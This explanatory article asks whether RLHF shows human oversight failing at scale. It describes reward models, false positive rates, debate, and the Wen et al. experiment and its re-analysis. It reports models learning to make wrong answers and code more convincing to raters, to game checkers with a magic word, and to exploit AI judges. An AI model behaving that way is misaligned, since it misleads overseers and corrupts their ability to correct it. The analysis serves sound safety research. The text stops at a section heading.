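# Do AI Models Trained on Human Feedback Show Human Oversight Failing at Scale?

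## How models are trained on human judgement, and what failing at scale would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate highly. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as making an answer helpful or a summary good. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022. It is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing a text, and alongside training on verifiable rewards, which a program computes, for example by running unit tests.

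RLHF assumes that people can tell good output from bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made wrong answers and faulty code more convincing to human raters but barely changed how often the model was correct. They called this effect unintended sophistry because the developers had not aimed for it. Whether such results show human oversight failing at scale depends on how training uses human judgement and on which of several meanings "failing at scale" has.

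### From comparisons to a trained model

Most accounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) describe the method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to prompts, and then trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those answers. The resulting model followed instructions tolerably well and produced outputs that people could compare.

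For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records which of two answers the contractor preferred. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a numerical score to an answer to a given prompt. Under a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores count, so a high score means that raters would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one, but the answer may still be wrong.

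In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Over many rounds, a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person needs to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted from the starting model. This is one way to limit optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards a higher reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When an AI judge supplies the ratings instead of people, the method is called RLAIF and is otherwise the same.

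### Correctness, approval and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an answer. Correctness is whether the answer is right, as experts with unlimited time might establish it. Approval is whether a human rater accepts it, usually in a few minutes. The training reward is the score used to train the model, which in ordinary RLHF is assigned by a reward model.

Human approval differs from correctness because raters are hurried, overlook subtle mistakes and tend to favour assertive or long answers. Raters who compare two answers also judge only which is better, not whether either is correct, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, and the pair still goes into the training data.

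Training reward also differs from human approval because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors and tested them on others, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, which is close to the human level of agreement but still wrong on about three comparisons in ten. This accuracy can also decline during training. As a policy improves, its answers to a given prompt become closer in quality, and *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that an evaluator trained on earlier answers may then give weaker signals about the current ones.

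The gap between approval and correctness is more dangerous than the gap between training reward and approval. If the training reward climbs while approval stays flat, people looking at the output can see that something has gone wrong. They would soon notice, for example, a policy that repeats rare words because of a quirk in the reward model. But if approval climbs while correctness stays flat, the output has misled the same people who are supposed to notice the problem.

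### Why accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as right, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater rejects. A false positive rate of 35% means that the rater accepts 35 of every 100 wrong answers, not that 35% of accepted answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues calculate the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This prevents changes in which questions the model fails from affecting the rate, though the wrong answers themselves can still change.

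In training, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. A false negative withholds reward from a good answer, but other good answers are still rewarded, and the policy can shift towards the kinds of correct answer that get accepted. A false positive rewards an error, which makes the policy more likely to repeat it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false positives "teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable".

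The clearest experimental support comes from automatic checkers, because researchers can plant errors in them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on decimal arithmetic. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as with a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The false positive rate at the start of such a run can be very low, because the model rarely writes "python" until training has rewarded it for doing so.

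Not every false positive makes accuracy collapse. With "Certainly" as the magic word, it stalled at 64.3%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that training tolerates a fair amount of error, and cautions that its results do not establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful. Much seems to depend on whether the mistake is random or repeatable. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many ratings, but a repeatable one remains, and for code *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) calls it a "standing reward for a specific wrong program". A human blind spot, such as a kind of bug that most reviewers never look for, is plausibly closer to the repeatable case.

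### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. Raters accept 80 of the correct answers. Of the 100 wrong answers, 70 contain obvious errors and 30 contain subtle ones. Raters accept 20% of the answers with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors. Now suppose training on the raters' approval leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, but 30 of the wrong answers now contain obvious errors and 70 contain subtle ones.

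| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100, of which raters accept 80 | 100, of which raters accept 80 |
| Obvious errors | 70, of which raters accept 14 | 30, of which raters accept 6 |
| Subtle errors | 30, of which raters accept 21 | 70, of which raters accept 49 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 55% |
| Overall approval | 57.5% | 67.5% |

Approval has risen by ten percentage points and the false positive rate by twenty. The model is right no more often than before, and no rater has become worse at judging any given item. Raters still approve 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones.

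Training would shift the mix towards subtle errors. On a question that the model cannot solve, all its attempts are wrong, but evaluators approve the subtle errors more than three times as often as the others. Training that reinforces answers with above-average scores will therefore reinforce subtle errors, even if the model has no intention to deceive. On questions that the model can solve, correct answers are still approved most often, but only 80% of the time, compared with 70% for subtle errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses "amplification" for the general process in which a mistake that is rare in the original model becomes common once training optimises against an evaluator that does not catch it.

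A developer who saw only the approval figures could not tell whether the answers had really improved, because turning about 44 of the original wrong answers, chosen at random, into correct ones would also bring approval to 67.5%. The ratings have also become a poorer guide for further training, because raters now accept correct answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 45.

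This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Lambert gives in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval was a fair guide to the correctness of the untrained model's answers, but it became a worse one once the model was trained to win approval.

Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that the training reward rises while what it was meant to measure fails to improve or gets worse. Formal definitions vary in strictness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first one, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor performance on the goal itself. They also proved that, across all possible policies, raising the stand-in is certain never to lower the true reward only if one of the two is constant, and so useless as a target. *Correlated Proxies* (2024)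 reserves the term for policies that end up worse on the true goal than the policy they started from. The worked example would not qualify under that definition, because correctness stays at 100 out of 200. Wahi also allows for cases in which quality merely stays the same. This wider usage fits the question of oversight better, since raters who see progress where there is none are already misjudging the model.

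### What "failing at scale" could mean

People who say that human oversight is failing at scale may be making any of four claims about error:

- Raters err often.
- Raters err more on harder tasks.
- Raters err more when the model they are judging is more capable.
- Training selects the errors that raters miss.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A high error rate alone doesn't show that oversight fails at scale, because the rate might have been just as high for the weak models of ten years ago. Agreement between raters is also a poor measure of error, because two people can agree on a wrong answer.

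Task difficulty and model capability are easy to confuse, since people give harder tasks to better models. Gupta and Joshi report that the two had different effects on an automatic evaluator working without reference answers. As the model it was checking got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. On harder problems, it rejected correct answers more often, with a rate of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Neither result could have been predicted from the other, and since no human was doing the judging, neither establishes how human evaluators would perform.

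Greater capability and training on approval can both raise the false positive rate, but they are separate effects. If the model before training, with its 70 obvious and 30 subtle errors, simply became more capable and answered 40 of the obvious cases correctly, it would make 60 errors, half of them subtle. Raters would accept 27 of them, down from 35. The false positive rate would rise from 35% to 45%, even though the model was now right 140 times out of 200 and fewer wrong answers got through. A rising false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how correctness changed. To show that training selects the errors people miss, an experimenter has to compare the same model before and after training on approval, with equally skilled raters and an independent check on the answers. To show that capability itself makes errors harder for raters to catch, the experimenter has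 to compare stronger and weaker models that did not learn from those raters' approval.

The volume of model output would also be a problem, even if raters never made a mistake. Elasky and colleagues describe the supervision of AI systems as potentially "scarce, limited, or less capable" than the systems themselves, and volume makes it scarce. Models produce far more output than people can check, which is why RLHF uses a reward model. Reliable raters could partly cope by checking a random sample, which would give them a good estimate of how often the model is wrong, even though they would never see most of its errors.

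Adding raters helps much less with shared blind spots. Suppose a large panel judges each answer in the worked example by majority vote, and each member independently accepts 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones, as before. The panel will reject almost every obvious error and accept almost every subtle one. Its false positive rate is 30% before training, slightly better than a single rater's 35%, but 70% after training, considerably worse than a single rater's 55%.

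## Four readings of the results

Few researchers who have written about these results deny that a model can gain approval without becoming more accurate. They disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training and whether developers can fix it without recreating the problem in another form. Their views fall roughly into four positions, and some researchers hold more than one.

### Oversight is failing

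On the most pessimistic reading, training turns any gap between what looks right and what is right into a target. The argument has four steps:

1. On some tasks, people regularly accept certain kinds of wrong output.
2. A reward model that learns from their ratings learns to accept those outputs too.
3. Training against the reward model makes these errors more common.
4. The developers who inspect the trained model are also people, and they overlook the same errors.

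The result would be the pattern in the worked example, where approval rose and accuracy did not.

Wen and colleagues regard fooling people as harder than fooling a reward model, because the policy receives the reward model's scores during training but no ratings from people. To fool people, the policy needs a trick that works on both the reward model and them. The researchers expected some tricks to work on both because the reward model learns from people.

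Developers usually discover that a metric is misleading by reading a few outputs. Wen and colleagues warn that such spot checks may not be enough here, and that they and their readers might be fooled too. Companies also use crowdsourced ratings to evaluate and advertise their models, so their evaluations may contain the same errors they are meant to detect.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) made a broader version of the argument years before these experiments. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person figure out whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning widens this gap because it makes it possible to try far more strategies. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement works to reduce complaints and make people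 report feeling safer, and eventually does so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not forecasting it. In the comments below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the argument to a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and "hard to supervise" if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more powerful one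 is fuzzy and hard to supervise. They argue that on such tasks, training for human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and agents that share their weights and training data may share their errors, so ten supporting papers could provide little more evidence than one.

Science usually recovers from poor judgement because later experiments reveal the mistakes. Physicists believed in a luminiferous aether until the results of Michelson and Morley, and then relativity, led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research can't safely rely on this kind of correction, because researchers would discover that a safety assessment was over-optimistic by deploying the unsafe system.

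This argument is strong, but only for tasks where raters make systematic errors and there is no other check on the answer, such as running a program to see whether it crashes. It also doesn't establish how large the effect is, because training on approval reinforces correct answers too. Whether a policy becomes more accurate or merely more persuasive depends on which is easier for it to learn.

### The incentive is real but the demonstrations are weak

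The main critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), start from that last point. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say it has already happened in commercial products. But they doubt that the experiment shows whether, or how strongly, models trained with ordinary RLHF act on the incentive.

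A policy that can't learn to give correct answers may be able to raise its reward only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues found that in the question-answering part of the experiment, the policy rarely received enough of the story to work out the answer, and the reward model received none of it. When they re-ran a single setting with the missing text and some other changes, accuracy rose along with the reward.

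They also distinguish user feedback from annotator feedback. The cases of manipulation in commercial products came from training on user feedback. Standard RLHF uses annotators, whom developers can select, instruct and check, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Evidence about what wins users' approval may therefore be a poor guide to what wins annotators' approval. Chandna and colleagues do not conclude that RLHF is safe. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they consider the risk plausible, especially for future models.

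Some arithmetic supports them, up to a point. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied AI judges, but his formula holds for any rater. Let A be the share of answers that are correct, F the false positive rate and M the false negative rate. Then

approval − accuracy = (1 − A) × F − A × M.

In the earlier worked example, the gap after training is 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175, the difference between 67.5% approval and 50% accuracy. The gap can never exceed 1 − A. If a model is right 90% of the time, approval can overstate its accuracy by at most ten percentage points, however gullible the raters are. Experiments therefore have the most room to find a large effect when the policy is unlikely to be right. The formula is less reassuring about the future, because people keep giving models harder tasks, on which accuracy is low again, and because it counts trivial and disastrous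 errors equally.

A reward model without the story can stand in, crudely, for a rater who cannot follow a difficult argument. But the policy also lacked most of the story, whereas the systems that worry people know more than their raters. The experiment therefore cannot show that a policy able to learn the right answers would learn persuasion instead.

### Oversight can be strengthened as models improve

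Two of the people behind the warnings above also helped to write the classic case for optimism. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn by imitating them. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but can judge the result, and ordinary training on human preferences works at this level. On harder tasks, a person would miss the flaw alone but could recognise it if someone pointed it out. On still harder ones, the person would also need someone to point out flaws in the criticism.

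Irving and colleagues compared the first two levels to P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku takes moments to check, even if it took an hour to solve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that, in general, producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not.

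Debate is meant to extend this advantage to answers a judge could not check alone. Suppose a debater gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can demand separate totals for the two halves of the range and say which is false. The debaters split that half again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They showed that if both sides play perfectly and the judge is a fast program that makes no mistakes, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. They offer this as an analogy, not a forecast of what human judges can do.

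*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that debate should scale better than alternatives such as updating the reward model during training, because the opponent can be a copy of the policy and so improves whenever the policy does. A policy that gets better at constructing plausible errors should also get better at finding them. In the paper's mathematics experiments, a weaker AI judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic's help than without it.

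### How far checking is easier than producing

The optimistic case depends entirely on checking work being easier than producing it, and the direct evidence for that is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on frontier mathematics, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is a weak test because a verifier can match the rate of correct steps without catching any errors. If 60% of the steps are right, a verifier that approves every step agrees with the human annotators 60% of the time.

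For some tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. Anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure by giving one an extra link, but it can be very hard to tell whether two arbitrary networks differ. Much practical work is similar. A programmer may be able to write a short, safe program but not to confirm that someone else's long program is safe. A rater faces the harder task, because they have to judge whatever the policy produces.

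Seeing the answer can also mislead the judge. Zhou had a model write answers to school mathematics problems, judge them itself and train on its own verdicts. The model learned to make plausible errors, many of which larger judges and judges from other developers also accepted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) likewise describes AI judges of school mathematics as easy to exploit, and the successful exploits were ordinary wrong solutions rather than strange strings of text. Telling Zhou's judge to recompute the answer barely helped, since it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted only about 1%.

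The remedy is impressive, but it requires the judge to find the answer first, so it gives up the advantage of only having to check, which the argument relies on. On a problem beyond its ability, the judge will usually get the answer wrong and reject a correct one. The method in this form does not apply to tasks with no single correct answer to compare against, such as writing an essay or a research plan. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which concerns such tasks, describes checking them as an approximate judgement of quality that raises the expected standard without guaranteeing a correct output.

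Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and may be unable to follow a dispute about one lemma in a proof that runs to thousands of pages. They also noted that many questions depend on the combined weight of much evidence, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. The comparison with NP assumes a checker that never errs, but human checkers do err, and a model can learn where through training.

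### The remedies relocate the problem

Some critics think that every remedy leaves a fallible judgement somewhere, and that training will exploit it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, writes that reward models, preference data and written principles "shift the alignment problem to the specification itself". He similarly objects to aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, because somebody then has to define a fair process.

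Much of the detail comes from people who are more hopeful about particular remedies. Bowkis and colleagues expect that better training and tools for human judges won't be enough, and note that when a method breaks a hard question into parts, some parts still require judgement on which experts disagree. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by improving their measures and banning abuses, but thought this work would eventually become too complex for unaided people and would need its own trial and error, aimed at another measurable target.

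Debate has the same weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical techniques moved human judges towards whichever side used them. They observe that "exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it". Kenton and colleagues, who are optimistic about debate, had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise won nearly every time by writing at length. They think debaters will probably hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

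Oversight may fail even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win in several ways without saying anything false, and can pick the one that also serves another purpose. For example, a debater who rightly argues that a bridge is safe might choose facts that also flatter the firm that built it. In their mathematical model of debate, small biases left the result unchanged while the extra information that reached the judge built up from round to round, so scoring only the verdicts would not detect the buildup.

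Moving a fallible judgement can still help, even though it is hard to dispute that one remains somewhere. For example, judging whether one number is prime is far safer than estimating how many primes lie below a million. Großmann himself finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, and Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is worthwhile as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

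### A test for solving versus relocating

Whether a remedy solves the problem or merely moves it is something that experimenters can measure, by asking three questions.

- **Does the remaining error shrink?** The comparison should cover the same task, with an independent check on the answers, and should count rejected correct answers as well as accepted wrong ones. A judge that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.
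- **Does the error grow again under further training?** Old outputs cannot settle this. The policy has to train against the new evaluator, while the experimenter tracks how well the evaluator's verdicts match the truth. Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking in this way, as a decline in the judge's reliability over the course of training.
- **Is the error easier to detect?** A missing case in a set of software tests sits in a file that an engineer can read and correct. A blind spot that a whole panel of experts shares may give no sign of its existence.

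If a remedy shrinks the error and keeps it small, it has solved the problem for that task and that amount of training. If the error shrinks only for a while, the remedy has delayed the problem, which may still be valuable. If the error stays the same size but becomes easy to find, developers are better off because they can fix it. If none of these things happens, it is fair to say that the remedy has only moved the error.

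Two of Zhou's remedies show the difference. When three AI judges all had to agree, the panel accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, but its false positive rate still rose from 44% to 55% as the policy trained. When the judge committed to its own answer first, the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout training. The second method also makes one kind of failure detectable. If a judge accepts wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, the answers it sees must be influencing it. Both remedies were tested on school mathematics with a judge that can solve most of the problems, so the results don't show whether either works on harder tasks.

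### Where the readings part

The table lists the cruxes, the points on which evidence should change someone's mind. Some predictions are inferences from the arguments, because the people making those arguments did not address every case.

| Crux | Oversight is failing | Demonstrations are weak | Oversight can be strengthened | Remedies relocate the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the central experiment stand? | The effect should return in a sound set-up, at least where raters judge badly | The effect should mostly vanish once the policy and reward model have the facts | Either result is possible for unaided raters | Either result is possible |
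| Do raters reward style over accuracy? | Yes, and training amplifies it | Users may do so more than annotators | Yes, but less when a critic exposes errors | Yes, and they do the same when they judge critiques |
| Does evaluator error grow with difficulty and capability? | It grows with both | It grows mainly where the policy cannot learn the right answer | It grows for unaided raters, but help from stronger models offsets this | It grows wherever unaided judgement remains |
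| Does debate work? | Not reliably on questions that require weighing much evidence | No specific prediction | Honest debaters win more often, and the judge stays reliable under training | Debaters learn to exploit the judge |
| Do expert and AI-assisted raters close the gap? | They catch more at first, then training favours what they miss | They help most when they have the relevant facts | Yes, if the assistance improves with the policy | Raters take on the assistant's errors |
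| Do verifiable rewards remove the problem? | Only on tasks with clear criteria | No specific prediction | They do where a program can check the whole task | Policies exploit whatever the program fails to check |

An experiment that gave the policy a fair chance to learn the right answers, and had human raters judge its outputs before and after training, would do much to settle whether oversight is failing or the demonstrations are merely weak. On remedies, optimists and sceptics agree about much of what unaided raters get wrong, but disagree about what happens when a policy trains for a long time against a judge who has help. Resolving that dispute requires longer runs, because an experiment that stops while the judge is still reliable cannot show whether the judge would have remained so.

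## The central experiment on misleading answers and code, and its re-analysis

Much of the case that RLHF teaches models to mislead people rests on one experiment by Wen and colleagues, because it had human raters judge a model's outputs both before and after training. It appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A year later, the conference's blog track published a re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They had re-run the code to build on it, and grew suspicious when the trained models kept giving the same answer.

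### Intended and unintended sophistry

Many earlier models had exploited their rewards without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to race a boat but circled to hit the same target repeatedly, and a summariser that earned a high automatic score for barely readable summaries. Other studies had produced models that might well mislead people, but only because the researchers had told the model to deceive, fine-tuned it to write insecure code when a trigger appeared, or built a flawed reward for it to exploit. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. They wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody steered it that way, under what they call "standard, innocuous practices".

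They claim that training made wrong outputs more convincing to people, and that it did so under conditions a developer might choose in good faith. The human study supports the first claim, and the re-analysis mostly challenges the second.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong answer from the four options. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

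Both policies were open models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered the reading questions after learning to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. Deepseek-Coder wrote the programs after learning to imitate reference solutions.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 votes cast by users, not paid annotators, on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing replies from two models.

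The programming task had no reward model, because there were too few human ratings of programs to train one. In a pilot study, raters mostly relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that most of the untrained model's programs passed.

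This reward used no human judgement during training. Wen and colleagues defend it as an imitation of their raters. It correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). It was still a verifiable reward with a very weak verifier, so the programming result bears on RLHF only to the extent that two easy tests resemble a hurried reviewer.

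### How the raters worked

The researchers hired 45 freelancers through Upwork to judge the answers and 20 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, to judge the programs. After each person had judged ten practice items, the researchers kept 35 freelancers and 10 students. They dismissed freelancers who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and students who cheated or were careless. If anything, this screening should have made the remaining raters harder to fool.

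Raters had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the trained or the untrained model, and nobody saw the same question twice. They earned more for correct judgements. They rated their confidence that each output was right on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of "unsure" counted as rejection.

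Each comparison covered 250 questions. Both models were right on 100, both were wrong on 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match how often each case occurred. They calculated false positive rates only where both models were wrong, so each rate rests on about 100 questions. If each output received one rating, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The increases they found are too large to be noise, but the exact size of those increases is uncertain.

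### What training changed

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because an "unsure" verdict on a correct answer counts as an error.

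The approval and error figures together show which mistakes became more common. If correctness stays the same, accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting one more correct output lowers approval and raises the error rate. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the new mistakes were wrong programs that raters accepted. With the task-specific reward model, about 11 of the 16 extra errors per 100 outputs were accepted wrong answers and about 5 were rejected correct ones, so raters in that setting had also become worse at judging good answers.

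Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The increases were statistically significant in all three settings, but barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters. The raters also did not put less effort into checking the trained model's output. On reading-comprehension questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

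### How the arguments and programs misled people

Both the trained and the untrained policy invented evidence on the reading questions, but the trained policy's evidence was more relevant and harder to dismiss. When asked about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained policy wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase, and supported this with invented quotations about the billions that open access would add to national economies. These figures had little to do with publishers' income, but a rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

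The trained policy also contradicted itself less. The untrained policy sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject its answer. In other arguments, the trained policy quoted sentences that were in the passage but did not support its conclusion, so a rater who looked up the quotation would find it.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the untrained policy's passed 58.3%. The rater accepted the worse program but could easily find the mistake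 in the better one because it was clearly laid out.

Raters also looked for familiar errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained policy made fewer of them. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must decide whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained policy's program checked the notes of the previous two customers even when there might not be two, and raters easily caught the error. The trained policy's program had no such obvious error and passed five tests written by the rater, but it was still wrong.

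### The correctness control and the failed probe

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, rewarding only the right option or a program that passed every APPS test. On a random 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The control shows that the training procedure worked, and it links the rise in persuasive errors to what was rewarded. It does not show that human ratings would have had the same effect as the rewards used in their place.

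The researchers also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could catch the problem without raters. In earlier work, researchers had built a probe that detected when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a trigger, was writing flawed code. Given one flawed output and one sound output, that probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time. An improved version did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

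Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that work on intended sophistry may fail on the unintended kind. The warning is sensible, but it is unclear why the probe failed. A sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, and the probe may be detecting the switch. A policy that has drifted towards plausible mistakes may have nothing comparable inside it, especially if it does not internally distinguish its mistakes from correct answers. Researchers still rely on the result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which tests open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, describes the experiment as the closest prior work. Its preregistered plan was to interpret a null result in one of its tests as another case of a probe failing to generalise to unintended sophistry.

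### A reading test without the reading

The re-analysis in ICLR Blogposts found that the training code had cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Llama 2 could process at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but the code cut far more than necessary. Llama 3.1, which could have processed the stories whole, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

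To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version was enough to establish the right answer. GPT-4o rated the shortened version insufficient for about 86 to 88% of questions. This estimate depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's ratings, though it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly with the full story. The prompt also set a high standard by asking whether the remaining text settled the answer unambiguously, so a shortened story rated insufficient could still make one option more likely.

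During training, the reward models saw only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so an argument built on an invented quotation could score as high as one built on a real quotation. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these features of the set-up. An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the passage is also missing from the list of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the beginning of each story, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

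In repeated runs of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they published already answered B in 88.5% of cases. If the correct answers are evenly split, a policy that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time. In the original experiment with the general reward model, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is what such a policy would score.

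The 98% figure comes from the re-runs, so the trained policies that the human raters saw may have been slightly less one-sided. Even so, the flat accuracy on reading questions is no longer much evidence about RLHF.

### The repaired run and the run that put the fault back

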